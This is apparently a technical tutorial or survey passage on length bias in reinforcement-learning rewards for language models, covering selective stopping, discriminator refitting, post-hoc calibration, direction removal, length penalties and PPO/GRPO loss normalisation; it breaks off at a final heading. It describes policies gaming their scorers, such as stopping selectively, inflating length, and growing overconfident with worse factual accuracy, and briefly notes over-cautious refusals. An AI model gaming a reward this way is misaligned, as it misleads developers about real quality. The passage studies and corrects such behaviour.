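Suppose a policy writes 1,000 texts. About 500 stop after one good sentence, and the other 500 have three sentences each, with about 500 good sentences among them. The average share of good sentences per text is then about ⅔, compared with ½ without selective stopping. The writing is no better, because only half of the 2,000 sentences are good. A developer can detect selective stopping by comparing the average share per text with the share among all sentences together. If only the average share per text rises, the policy is choosing when to stop, not writing better sentences.

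The options differ in how well they deal with these two problems:

| Option | Removes the effect of spread? | Removes the gain from selective stopping? |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the feature | Yes | Yes |
| Rate or average | No | No |
| Moving window | No | No |
| Comparison with texts of the same length | Yes | No, if the table is fixed |
| Section of fixed size, at random | No | No |
| Section of fixed size, at the start | Yes | Yes |
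| Minimum length | Reduces it | Reduces it |
| Length drawn from outside | Yes | Yes |

The score of a randomly chosen section has the same distribution at every text length, so it meets the definition of length-independence. But PPO maximises the expected score, which for a given text is the average over all the sections the scorer might pick. That average varies less in a long text, as the moving-window average does. Scoring a section at the start avoids this averaging because the score depends on the same words every time. Stopping later can't change those words, so selective stopping gains nothing as long as every text is long enough to fill the section. However, everything after the section goes unscored.

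Comparing texts of the same length removes the effect of spread because, at every length, each decile contains a tenth of the original texts. The policy can still benefit from selective stopping, since a single good sentence ranks high among the original one-sentence texts. Rebuilding the table from the policy's current texts would reduce this benefit, because once nearly all one-sentence texts are good, a good one is only typical.

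A minimum length can make both problems small. With a minimum of 200 tokens, the standard deviation is at most 0.14, and the advantage over 400 tokens at β = 0.1 drops from a factor of 1,800 to 1.6. To illustrate selective stopping, suppose a policy stops as soon as it's allowed to if more than half its sentences are good, and otherwise keeps writing until the share is back near one half. Its average share of good sentences is 0.75 with no minimum and 0.55 with a minimum of 16 sentences.

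Replacing the average with a sum that gives each good sentence +½ and each bad one −½ removes the gain from selective stopping when good and bad sentences are equally likely, because the expected total is then zero whenever the policy stops. But the spread of the sum grows with length, which favours long texts when β is small. And once more than half the sentences are good, the sum favours extra length, as the summed step rewards did.

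### Removing length or refitting the reward

In the examples so far, length affects other features. It can also be a feature in its own right, and *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* compares rewards with and without it. Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal developed a method called PARED, which learns a reward from example answers, or demonstrations. A classifier called the *discriminator* learns to tell the demonstrations from the policy's own answers, and an answer earns more reward the more it resembles a demonstration:

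r = log D(z)

Here z is the list of an answer's features and D(z) is the estimated probability that the answer is a demonstration. The full version has eight features: ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness from another language model, the proportions of five topics, and the number of tokens divided by 2,048. The other version omits the token count. The discriminator is a logistic regression on the features, their squares and their pairwise products, so a developer can see from its coefficients how it uses length.

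The main experiment used 4,000 demonstrations by GPT-5.1, half written for adults and half for children, with a separate discriminator for each audience. The policy was a three-billion-parameter Qwen model. Wiliński and colleagues trained it for 1,250 steps with GRPO, not PPO, at a KL penalty of β = 0.01. In some runs, they first fine-tuned it on the demonstrations.

They also compared a *frozen* discriminator, which stays as it was at the start of training, with a *refitted* one, which is retrained before each new batch is scored. The retraining puts half the weight on the original data and half on the policy's recent answers and matching demonstrations.

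In the frozen eight-feature reward, length had positive coefficients for both audiences. For adults, they were 2.57 on length and 2.75 on its square. The fine-tuned policy's answers grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, which would multiply the estimated odds that an answer is a demonstration by about 10, ignoring the terms that multiply length by other features. The demonstrations averaged only 532 tokens.

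By the end, a demonstration scored higher than one of the policy's answers in only about 8% of comparisons. The reward alone would have made this look like a great success. With refitting, answers grew by only about 95 tokens, and the discriminator ranked the demonstration higher 54% of the time, close to chance. Once the policy's answers are longer than the demonstrations, extra length indicates that an answer came from the policy, and refitting changes the reward accordingly.

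Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then compared the trained models' answers with those of the original Qwen model on 400 new prompts for each audience. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each trained model won, excluding ties, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Starting model | Length a feature? | Frozen | Refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | No | 83.7 (80.8–86.3) | 84.6 (81.7–87.1) |
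| Fine-tuned | Yes | 58.1 (54.3–61.8) | 85.8 (83.0–88.2) |
| Original | No | 83.2 (80.0–86.0) | 84.6 (81.5–87.3) |
| Original | Yes | 67.0 (63.0–70.6) | 72.1 (68.4–75.5) |

Fine-tuning alone had reached 79.0%, so reinforcement learning with a length feature and a frozen reward made the model much worse. Either removing the length feature or refitting the reward prevented this.

The results for the fine-tuned model don't show which of those two remedies is better. The run that kept length and refitted the reward had the best figure, 85.8%, but the run that refitted the reward without length reached 84.6%. Their intervals overlap almost completely, and the difference of 1.2 points is smaller than its standard error of about 1.9. The run with a frozen reward and no length was only 2.1 points behind the best. The intervals also cover only the uncertainty from the limited number of comparisons,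 and another training run with the same settings might easily differ by as much.

Wiliński and colleagues advise comparing frozen and refitted rewards only within each set of features, because they judged the seven-feature and eight-feature models in separate batches. The difference between batches may have been small. A model fine-tuned on only 500 demonstrations won 57.9% in the batch with length and 58.0% in the batch without it, but this is evidence from only one model.

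If the batches are comparable, leaving length out worked better in the runs that started from the original model. With refitting, these runs reached 84.6% without length and 72.1% with it, and the intervals are far apart. The reason is unclear, but it can't be runaway length, because lengths in these runs stayed close to those of the demonstrations under both the frozen and the refitted reward.

Removing length from the reward features is therefore the safer default. All four versions without it won between 83% and 85% of comparisons, whatever the starting model and whether or not the reward was refitted. Versions with it won between 58% and 86%. Leaving length out also takes less work, because the reward doesn't need continual refitting. But the other features still need testing for length bias, since the model that rates helpfulness may itself give longer answers higher scores.

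Keeping length in the reward makes sense when the developer wants the policy to match the length of the demonstrations, for example because children need shorter answers. The reward should then favour a particular range of lengths. Refitting is one way to do this, but here the refitted policy's answers were still about 120 tokens longer than the demonstrations, and the distance between the two length distributions grew during training. A developer who already knows the desired range could set it directly, with a word range for each task, as in SlopBench, or with target lengths drawn from the demonstrations.

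## Correcting a score that cannot be rewritten

Reward models and language-model judges have no formula to edit, so a developer has to correct their scores afterwards, change the network that produces them, or add a reward term that counteracts the scores' effect on length.

*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* used GRPO to train an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to write ten varied stories for each prompt. A judge model labelled each story's genre, style and tone, listed its named entities, and checked that it followed the prompt and reached an ending. Stories earned more reward when they differed from the others in their group. Training tended to shorten the stories, and dividing a genre label by the number of words would make no sense, so the paper added a term to the reward to correct for length.

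One likely cause is the limit of 700 tokens. The original model's stories averaged 481 words, which is close to that limit, and 27% of them failed the check for a complete story. A shorter story is less likely to be cut off, so the check rewards writing less. To stop this, the reward included a penalty for a story of L words:

penalty = max(0, 1 − L/481)

A story at three quarters of the original average length loses 0.25 points, and a story above the average loses nothing. With this penalty, the trained model averaged 484 words. Two exponential penalties were too weak and left the averages at 366 and 410 words.

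The linear penalty offset the pressure to shorten but did not remove it. It worked because its slope happened to suit this judge and this model, and another judge might need a different slope.

### Subtracting a fitted length curve

A correction can also estimate how much of each score comes from length. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, assume that a reward model's score is the sum of a sound score q and a bias b that depends only on length:

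r(x, y) = q(x, y) + b(L)

They estimate b from answers that the reward model has already scored, without retraining anything:

1. Record the score and the length in characters of every answer in a large batch.
2. At each length, fit a straight line to the scores of answers of similar length, giving the closest lengths the most weight. The line's value at that length is one point on the curve.
3. Give less weight to answers whose scores lie far from the curve, and fit it again. Repeat this a few times.
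4. Subtract the curve's value at an answer's length from that answer's score.

Suppose a reward model gives a short explanation 1.0 and a long one 1.8, while the curve is at 0.9 for the short length and 1.9 for the long one. Subtracting the curve gives corrected scores of 0.1 and −0.1. The short explanation now ranks higher because it scored slightly better than usual for its length, and the long one slightly worse.

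The fit takes about 30 seconds for 300,000 answers on one processor, and a few hundred answers are enough for a usable curve. Huang and colleagues tested 33 reward models on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which the better answer is known. The correction reduced the average absolute correlation between score and length from 0.29 to 0.02 and raised accuracy by an average of 3.11 points. Accuracy fell for a few models, by about one point at most.

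They also trained language models on the corrected scores. For each of about 60,000 prompts, a reward model scored five answers, and the best and worst became a training pair. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns directly from such pairs, without PPO. The table shows results with one of their two reward models. The win rates come from a benchmark that adjusts statistically for length.

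| Scores used in training | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 23.9%, 1,967 characters | 47.0%, 1,521 characters |
| Uncorrected | 41.8%, 2,404 characters | 62.8%, 2,365 characters |
| Fixed length penalty | 50.0%, 1,989 characters | 67.5%, 1,491 characters |
| Fitted curve | 51.4%, 1,867 characters | 69.5%, 1,798 characters |

Both corrections helped a lot, and the curve was only 1 to 2 points better than a simple penalty here. DPO also makes the correction easier than PPO would, because all the answers are written and scored before training starts. A PPO policy keeps changing what it writes, so a curve fitted at the start would gradually go out of date. The developer would have to refit it, as Wiliński and colleagues refitted their discriminator.

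The method assumes that long and short answers are equally good on average. If longer answers are better, it removes that advantage from their scores, as the table of deciles does. The separate offsets of Li and colleagues avoid this problem but require an answer key.

Huang and colleagues offer a multiplier that controls how much of the curve to subtract. Lamparth and colleagues report that the best value on RewardBench was about 1.4, which subtracts more than the whole estimated bias. This suggests the better answers in RewardBench tend to be short. If so, part of the 3.11-point gain may come from matching that tendency.

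Another weakness is that the curve mixes answers to different prompts. After this correction, four of five reward models favoured shorter answers to the same open-ended prompt, but all five favoured longer answers to mathematics problems. A curve fitted to scores and lengths measured relative to each prompt's average would probably do better.

### Retraining the reward model

*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) builds the curve into the reward model's training. The method starts with an ordinary reward model and trains a small second network to predict that model's scores from answer length alone. The reward model then trains on human preferences again, with a penalty whenever its scores correlate with the small network's predictions. The two networks take turns training, eight steps each, so the small one can learn any bias that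 remains.

The learned curve rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and sometimes fell slightly. A penalty with one fixed slope can't match that shape, because a slope steep enough for short answers subtracts too much from the scores of long ones.

Zhao and colleagues split their test pairs by whether people preferred the longer or shorter answer. The table gives the share of pairs that each seven-billion-parameter reward model ranked correctly.

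| | All pairs | Longer answer preferred | Shorter answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% |
| Length penalty | 70.5% | 79.8% | 59.0% |
| ODIN | 70.1% | 78.6% | 59.5% |
| Fitted by the small network | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% |

The two reward models had nearly the same overall accuracy, but the ordinary one was far less reliable when the shorter answer was better. DPO training with the new reward model produced answers averaging 174 tokens instead of 254 and raised the length-adjusted win rate from 58.6% to 62.2%. Zhao and colleagues didn't try PPO because of its cost and its sensitivity to settings.

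ODIN (2024), the older method in the table, gives the reward model two output layers, or heads. It trains one to track length and the other to score quality without correlating with length. Only the quality head supplies the reward. ODIN minimises linear correlation, so the quality score can still depend on length in a nonlinear way. Removing length this way can also remove something useful. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2025 test by Bu and colleagues in which a two-head model failed more than twice as often on prompts where people wanted the longer answer.

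The DIR method, from *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, handles curved relationships by penalising mutual information, a measure of dependence that is zero only when two quantities are independent.

### Removing a length direction from the network

A reward model first turns an answer into a long list of numbers, its internal representation, and then computes the score from that list. *One Bias After Another* looks for the part of the representation that changes with length and deletes it. The procedure needs pairs of texts that differ in length but not in correctness:

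1. Take a correct solution to a school mathematics problem and have a language model write a wordier version of it. The originals averaged 171 words and the wordier versions 477.
2. Run both versions through the reward model and save the representation h at the last token.
3. Average the representations of the wordy solutions, subtract the average for the concise ones, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction p.
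4. For every new answer, remove the part of h that lies along p, and compute the score from what is left:

h_new = h − (p · h) p

In many reward models the last step is linear, so the score is w · h plus a constant. Substituting h_new shows what the deletion does:

new score = old score − (w · p)(p · h)

This is also a length penalty, but it uses the network's own representation of wordiness, p · h, instead of the word count. The reward model's weights determine the size of the penalty. If w · p is 0.2, and a wordy answer has p · h = 5 while a concise one has p · h = 2, the wordy answer loses 1.0 points and the concise one loses 0.4. If the reward model penalizes long answers, w · p is negative and the same step adds points to them, so the developer doesn't need to know whether the bias is toward long or short answers.

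An older reward model favored wordy solutions, while several newer ones sometimes scored a concise wrong solution above a wordy correct one. The correction reduced both errors. On a broader benchmark, it cut the older model's correlation between score and length from 0.61 to 0.07 but raised one newer model's from 0.27 to 0.31. Correcting a bias against wordy mathematical solutions can therefore strengthen a bias toward length elsewhere. Average accuracy on that benchmark fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

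Lamparth and colleagues compared this method with the fitted curve on the same five reward models. They used each reward model to select the highest-scoring of 64 answers to a prompt, which approximates training a policy but takes less compute. The table gives the correlation between score and length among answers to the same prompt, averaged in absolute value over the five models. Win rates compare the answers selected by each corrected reward model with those selected by the uncorrected one.

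| | No correction | Fitted curve | Direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, open-ended prompts | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Correlation, mathematics | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Win rate, open-ended prompts | 50% | 49.7% | 51.1% |
| Accuracy, mathematics | 62.1% | 61.2% | 62.8% |

Removing the direction worked better on every row, probably because this method compares answers to the same question. But the gains in quality are small and uneven. Nearly all of the improvement in mathematics came from the older model, which rose from 32.8% to 36.4%. On open-ended prompts, one newer model's picks won only 46.2% of comparisons after the correction.

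The method also has practical limits. It requires access to the network's internals, so it can't correct a judge that the developer can only reach through a company's interface. For the open-ended prompts, *One Bias After Another* computed a new direction from similar prompts instead of reusing the one from mathematics. When used against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, the method couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without side effects such as less agreement with right ones.

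### How a length penalty can fail

The simplest correction subtracts a fixed amount for every word or token. It works with any scorer, including one whose internals are hidden, but the amount has to suit the scorer's scale. Huang and colleagues applied the same penalty, 0.001 points per character, to eight reward models and used each to rank 184 language models. With one reward model, the penalty lowered the ranking's correlation with an established ranking from 0.89 to 0.72. With another, it had almost no effect. For that reward model, a measure of how much win rates changed when a language model was told to be brief or wordy stayed at 37.8% with the penalty, but was 11.8% with the fitted curve.

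A penalty on short text can also fail because it is too small to offset the deductions for errors in longer text. Suppose a developer subtracts 0.15 points per error and adds a penalty like the one for short stories, with a target of 480 words. If the policy makes one error every 60 words, a 240-word text loses 0.60 points for four errors and 0.50 for being half the target length, a total of 1.10. An empty text scores higher because it loses only 1.00, all for its length. Each added word reduces the length penalty by 0.0021 points but adds an expected 0.0025 points in error deductions.

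The short-story reward avoids this with a separate rule that gives any text of fewer than 50 words a quality score of −1. A story that passes the basic checks gets at least 0, and the length penalty is at most 1, so a very short text can't score higher than a story that passes.

In mathematics, a penalty on long text can discourage reasoning on the problems that need it. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 point and every 100 tokens subtracts 0.02. On an easy problem, a 1,000-token solution is right 80% of the time and a 50-token guess 20% of the time. Working through the problem gains 0.60 points on average and adds 0.19 to the penalty, so it is worthwhile. On a hard problem, the chances might be 10% and 2%. Working through it then gains only 0.08 points and still adds 0.19 to the penalty, so the policy scores higher by guessing. It also stops producing the occasional correct solutions it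 could have learned from.

These figures are invented, but Lamparth and colleagues cite work by Yuan and colleagues (2026) in which always-on penalties caused reasoning to collapse. They also cite Miao and colleagues (2025), who tested Singhal and colleagues' length penalty with PPO on three other language models. Quality still declined late in training, and the remaining problem was over-cautious refusals. Miao and colleagues showed this with examples but didn't measure whether refusals were more common with the penalty than without it.

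### Shorter answers and worse facts

Lamparth and colleagues ran the most careful test of such side effects. They use the term *reward bias substitution* for cases where a correction reduces one bias but the generator learns to exploit another during training.

They trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO for 600 steps, on prompts from a general instruction dataset. An eight-billion-parameter reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, scored the answers. The KL penalty was β = 0.02, each group had four answers, and no answer could exceed 256 tokens. The reward was

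r(x, y) = reward-model score − λ · (tokens / 100)

They trained four policies at each of three λ values (0, 4 and 8), which makes it possible to separate the effect of the penalty from chance variation between runs.

To test factual knowledge, each policy answered 1,000 trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset and gave the probability that each answer was right. Each policy also answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

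| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length, in tokens | 192 | 204 (194–212) | 188 (181–195) | 170 (161–179) |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 (0.59–0.62) | 0.61 (0.59–0.63) | 0.62 (0.60–0.63) |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 (0.53–0.58) | 0.52 (0.47–0.57) | 0.41 (0.29–0.52) |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 (0.78–0.82) | 0.82 (0.80–0.83) | 0.84 (0.82–0.85) |
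| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 (0.23–0.28) | 0.30 (0.26–0.34) | 0.41 (0.32–0.50) |
| Confidence ranks right above wrong | 0.71 | 0.72 (0.71–0.74) | 0.71 (0.67–0.74) | 0.65 (0.62–0.69) |

Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. The last row is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer came with higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 would mean the confidence was useless for telling them apart.

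The penalty cut length by 17% at λ = 8, but trivia accuracy fell by 15 percentage points and the policies became slightly more confident in their answers. Training without a penalty changed neither accuracy nor confidence, so the penalty caused both changes. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have considered the correction a success.

Lamparth and colleagues describe the result as optimisation moving from length to confidence. Their explanation is plausible. Phrases that express doubt add length, so a length penalty discourages them, and reward models already tend to score them lower. *One Bias After Another* tested five reward models, including this one, and found that putting "I'm not entirely sure" before a correct answer lowered their accuracy in picking it by 22.6% on average.

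But stated confidence rose by only 4 points, much less than accuracy fell, so most of the growth in calibration error came from wrong answers. A preference for confident wording doesn't obviously explain why a model would answer fewer factual questions correctly. Lamparth and colleagues didn't test whether the reward model scored the penalised policies' answers higher for confidence, or whether those policies refused more questions. The evidence that the penalty did harm is therefore stronger than the evidence for how it did so.

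The size of the harm is also uncertain. At λ = 8, the interval for trivia accuracy runs from 0.29 to 0.52, so the four policies differed a lot. At λ = 4, the changes are in the same direction but could be due to chance. All the runs used the same policy model, reward model and set of prompts.

### Why a fixed test set cannot certify a correction

Developers usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, such as RewardBench. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no measurement on such a set can reliably show whether the correction will work in training, even if the true quality of every answer in the set is known.

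Their proof uses a score with three parts:

r = a · length + b · confidence + w · quality

Suppose each property is on a standard scale and follows a bell curve (formally, a joint normal distribution) among the reference policy's texts. As shown earlier, weakening the KL penalty changes the mean of a property at a rate equal to its covariance with the score. With bell curves those covariances stay constant during optimisation, so the total change is simply the covariance divided by β. Deleting the length term from the score therefore has these effects on the optimal policy:

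change in mean confidence = −a · Cov(length, confidence) / β

change in mean quality = −a · Cov(length, quality) / β

The covariances in these formulas come from the reference policy's texts. The table shows the same correction for four reference policies, with a = 1 and β = 1.

| Cov(length, confidence) | Cov(length, quality) | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
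| 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | Success |
| −0.3 | −0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | Better text, but more confident |
| −0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | −0.3 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | Overcorrection |

All four rows use the same test set, reward model and correction. Every measurement on the test set is therefore the same in each row and can't be used to tell the success from the failures.

In the formulas, the weight on confidence, b, is the same before and after the correction. Confidence rises in the middle two rows because long texts were less confident, so the reward for length had been holding confidence down. Substitution here means that removing one bias can uncover another that was already there.

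The theorem proves that such cases exist, but not that they are common. It also applies to test sets that differ from what the reference policy writes, as standard benchmarks do. A developer who samples from the reference policy can measure the covariances and, in this simple model, use them to predict the outcome. With a real reward model, the covariances change during training, so the prediction may not hold for long.

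Fixed test sets remain useful for choosing between reward models. In an experiment cited by Lamparth and colleagues, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained ten reward models and optimised a policy against each. The rank correlation between RewardBench accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy was 0.75 when the reward model picked the best of several answers and 0.61 with PPO. These correlations are strong enough for shortlisting reward models but far too weak to confirm that a particular correction works.

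### Checking the trained policy's own texts

The remedy is to optimise one policy against the original score and another against the corrected score, then compare what they write. Lamparth and colleagues prove that this comparison is enough to identify the four outcomes if it measures true quality and every other feature that might be exploited. The proof is short because those same measurements define the outcomes. It is harder to choose the features and find a trustworthy measure of quality.

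When correcting for length, they recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. Sycophancy is on the list because it can also vary with length. Eight language models gave 14,375 answers to people describing personal conflicts. After adjusting for the model and the prompt, answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't. Pressure to write less could therefore favour agreement, although the GRPO runs showed no clear change in how often policies gave in to a user's objection.

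A developer can test the correction without a full training run, either by using the reward model to select the best of many sampled answers or by running PPO or GRPO for a short time. Lamparth and colleagues suggest repeating the test with at least two reference policies from different model families, since the same correction can succeed with one and fail with another. Quality judgments should not rely on the same criteria as the reward, or they may share its mistakes.

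The developer should compare the spread of scores before and after the correction. Halving the spread has the same effect as doubling β, so an improvement might come from weaker optimisation rather than from less bias. Rescaling the corrected scores to their original standard deviation removes this ambiguity.

If quality falls, the correction is worth trying at a quarter, half and three quarters of its strength. If quality improves at partial strength, the full correction was too strong. If no strength helps, length probably carried real information about quality that rescaling cannot restore.

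Few developers of such corrections have done these checks. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works and found that none reported enough to rule out substitution. Twelve of the works showed in tests that the trained policy's quality had improved, but didn't report what happened to a stated list of other features.

### What this means for features with a formula

A fitted curve, a deleted direction and a tuned penalty are all estimated from a sample of texts, and they can fail when the policy's texts change. A feature that scores only the first 50 words ignores everything after them, whichever policy wrote the text. When a score mixes formulas with a judge's ratings, it makes sense to rewrite the formulas and apply a correction only to the ratings. In the bread score, only the sentence ratings might need correcting.

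Rewriting a feature can still have side effects, because removing a reward for short text also changes everything that varied with length. Without the original bread score's reward for short text, the explanations may get longer and make more factual claims, some of them false, and the score doesn't check facts. Even after making every feature length-independent, a developer should therefore compare the policies trained before and after the change, including on properties the score doesn't measure, such as factual accuracy, expressions of doubt and agreement with the user.

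## Length pressure that comes from the training algorithm

Text length can drift during training even if every feature in the score is length-independent. PPO turns the score into a policy update using an advantage estimate, a KL penalty and an averaged loss, each of which can treat long and short texts differently. A change in length therefore does not prove that the score depends on length.

In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) used PPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on four competition problems it never solved, so every answer scored −0.5 regardless of length. The answers grew longer anyway, and the loss fell as they grew. The experiment covered only one small model and four problems, but because the score was constant, the growth must have come from the training algorithm.

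### Dividing the loss by length

PPO's objective for language models adds up one term per token. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, checked five open-source PPO implementations and found that all five divide each text's total by its length. They suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where every sequence has the same length and the division only changes the scale. GRPO's published formula contains the same division:

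J = (1/G) Σᵢ (1/nᵢ) Σₜ ℓᵢₜ

Here G is the number of texts in the group, nᵢ is the length of text i, and ℓᵢₜ is the clipped term for one token. An advantage of −1 gives each token a weight of −0.01 in a 100-token text and −0.0025 in a 400-token text. Training therefore discourages each token in the shorter text four times as strongly as each token in the longer one. The same ratio applies when the advantage is +1 and training encourages the tokens.

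Suppose a policy has written 99 tokens and is equally likely to stop at the next one or continue to 400, and both texts get an advantage of −1. Without division by length, the pushes against stopping and against continuing cancel out. Dividing by length gives the push against stopping a weight of 0.01 (1/100) and the push against continuing a weight of only 0.0025 (1/400), so continuing becomes more likely. If both advantages were +1, stopping would become more likely.

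Fatemi and colleagues object that the division can't fully explain the length pressure, because a longer text also has more terms in its sum. Those terms do affect the size of the loss, but the extra 300 tokens come after the decision to continue, so they don't change how strongly training affects that decision. The two papers still agree that negative advantages favour long text and positive ones favour short text.

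For the first update on a batch, dividing the loss by length has the same average effect as dividing each text's advantage by its length. Adding a constant to every advantage normally doesn't change the average update, but it does when the advantages are then divided by length. For example, an advantage of −0.5 for every text becomes −0.005 at 100 tokens and −0.00125 at 400, so the update favors the longer text.

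GRPO has some protection against this because the advantages in a group add up to zero. If two of eight answers are right, each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58, so the totals are +3.46 and −3.46. When right and wrong answers have the same spread of lengths, the pushes towards shorter and longer text cancel out. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) suggests that hard training sets lengthen answers because more of the answers are wrong. The number of wrong answers can't explain the effect by itself, since each one gets a smaller negative advantage when there are more of them.

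The balance between pressure toward longer and shorter answers can still fail if the policy can detect partway through that an answer is going badly. It can then lower the penalty per token by extending bad answers and raise the reward per token by ending good ones soon. The average length may well rise, because answers can grow by thousands of tokens but have limited room to shrink.

### Lambda and the value network

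PPO's advantage estimate has a length effect of its own. Recall that λ controls how far credit for the final score spreads back through the text. Fatemi and colleagues use λ = 0.95, with the score arriving at the last token. Let R be the error there, meaning the score minus what the value network predicted just before. If the network's predictions hardly change earlier in the text, the average loss over n tokens is roughly

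−R / (n(1 − λ))

With R = −0.5, the loss is 0.10 for a 100-token text and 0.025 for a 400-token text. With R = +0.5, the losses are −0.10 and −0.025, so the short text has the lower loss. Fatemi and colleagues conclude that PPO favours long text when the reward is negative and short text when it is positive.

The advantages explain how the policy learns this, which the loss alone can't do because the optimiser can't change the length of a text it has already sampled. The end token receives the whole of R, a token 14 places earlier receives about half, and a token 100 places earlier receives under 1%. If the chance of stopping is 1% at every step, a decision to continue receives 16% of R on average. When R is −0.5, stopping therefore receives −0.5 and continuing receives −0.08 on average, so training makes stopping less likely even if the code never divides by length.

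Setting λ to 1 gives every token the same R and removes this difference. But errors in the value network's predictions then add up over the text, and Fatemi and colleagues found that training was slower and less stable. They recommend keeping λ below 1.

The pressure also depends on the value network's predictions being wrong. Once the network predicts −0.5 for texts that always score −0.5, R is zero and the pressure on length disappears. Fatemi and colleagues argue that the predictions usually stop short of the true value because they start near zero and a penalty keeps them close to their previous values. A developer can check this by plotting average R during training.

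Fatemi and colleagues also trained the model on problems it could sometimes solve. PPO training on eight such problems cut the average answer length across four benchmarks from 6,848 to 3,119 tokens, while average accuracy rose from 57.0% to 58.4%. Accuracy fell by one to three points on the three mathematics benchmarks and rose by 12.5 points on the fourth. These runs fit the theory but are weaker evidence for it than the constant-score run. The same model's correct answers on one benchmark averaged 3,518 tokens and its wrong ones 11,519, so a score for correctness would have favoured shorter text under any algorithm.

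### A KL penalty added up over tokens

The usual PPO set-up applies a KL penalty to each token. If the policy diverges from the reference policy by an average of 0.05 per token, the total penalty is 5β for a 100-token text and 20β for a 400-token text. At β = 0.1, the penalties are 0.5 and 2 points, so if both texts have the same score, the short one ends up with 1.5 points more after the penalty.

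This is consistent with the earlier result that optimisation leaves lengths unchanged when score and length are independent, because that result describes the optimal policy, for which the total KL penalty on a text depends only on its score. Training rarely reaches that policy. If training has made the wording more formal throughout, the policy incurs a small penalty at every token, including those where formality didn't raise the score, and it can reduce the total by ending the text sooner.

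Averaging the divergence penalty over the tokens in each text removes the extra penalty for length, but the policy can then lower the average penalty by adding text that matches the reference policy. For example, if a 100-token passage has a divergence of 0.05 per token and the next 300 tokens are exactly as the reference policy would write them, the average divergence is 0.0125.

Fatemi and colleagues attribute a collapse in output length under GRPO to the KL penalty. Every answer to their four unsolvable problems scored zero, so every advantage was zero and only the KL term remained in the loss. The model soon produced outputs of fewer than 80 tokens, and they suggest this was probably because short answers incur a smaller penalty. They plot the minimum length, so typical answers may have shrunk less.

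The explanation looks incomplete. A policy that still matches its reference has a KL penalty of zero at any length, so something else must have moved it away from the reference first. GRPO's usual formula also averages the KL term over a text's tokens. Still, the run shows that length can change when the score has no influence.

### Weighting tokens equally

The remedies for division by length all give a token the same weight in short and long texts. The table includes group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO), a method related to GRPO that clips whole texts instead of single tokens. In the GSPO formula, sᵢ is the geometric mean of the token ratios ρ in text i, and Aᵢ is the text's advantage.

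| Method | Objective for one group | Weight of a token in a 100-token text, compared with a 400-token text |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | (1/G) Σᵢ (1/nᵢ) Σₜ ℓᵢₜ | 4 times |
| Token-level average | (1/N) Σᵢ Σₜ ℓᵢₜ, where N is the group's total tokens | Equal |
| Dr. GRPO | (1/G) Σᵢ (1/C) Σₜ ℓᵢₜ, where C is a constant | Equal |
| GSPO | (1/G) Σᵢ min(sᵢAᵢ, clip(sᵢ)Aᵢ) | 4 times |
| LUSPO | (1/G) Σᵢ nᵢ · min(sᵢAᵢ, clip(sᵢ)Aᵢ) | Equal |

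GSPO implicitly divides by length because it takes the geometric mean of the token probability ratios. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* introduces LUSPO, which cancels this division by multiplying each sequence's loss by its length.

Liu, Chen and colleagues proposed Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right") and suggest the maximum length as the constant. They compared it with GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, rewarding only correct answers. Answers lengthened at first under both methods, but only GRPO's kept growing after the reward had nearly levelled off. Dr. GRPO's wrong answers on the test problems were also much shorter. However, Dr. GRPO also stops dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length.

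Token-level averaging suits models whose answers are meant to vary in length. *Learning When to Think* (2026) uses it to train a model that chooses between brief and long reasoning, because GRPO's division by answer length would weaken learning from the long answers to the hardest problems.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Balanced Aggregation* that longer answers can dominate an update that averages over all tokens in a group. If a group has four right answers of 100 tokens and four wrong ones of 400, the wrong answers supply four fifths of the tokens. They instead average over tokens separately for above-average and below-average answers, then weight the two results by the number of answers in each set. This method had the highest final accuracy in three of four comparisons that changed only the averaging.

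They call the dominance of long wrong answers a bias, while Liu, Chen and colleagues call the equal-weight version unbiased. The disagreement is partly about what "bias" means. Weighting tokens equally and dividing by a constant gives the correct gradient of the expected score on average, but individual updates can still be lopsided and unstable. A developer who mainly wants to avoid artificial length pressure should start with the constant divisor and consider the balanced version if training is unstable.

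### How much the division matters

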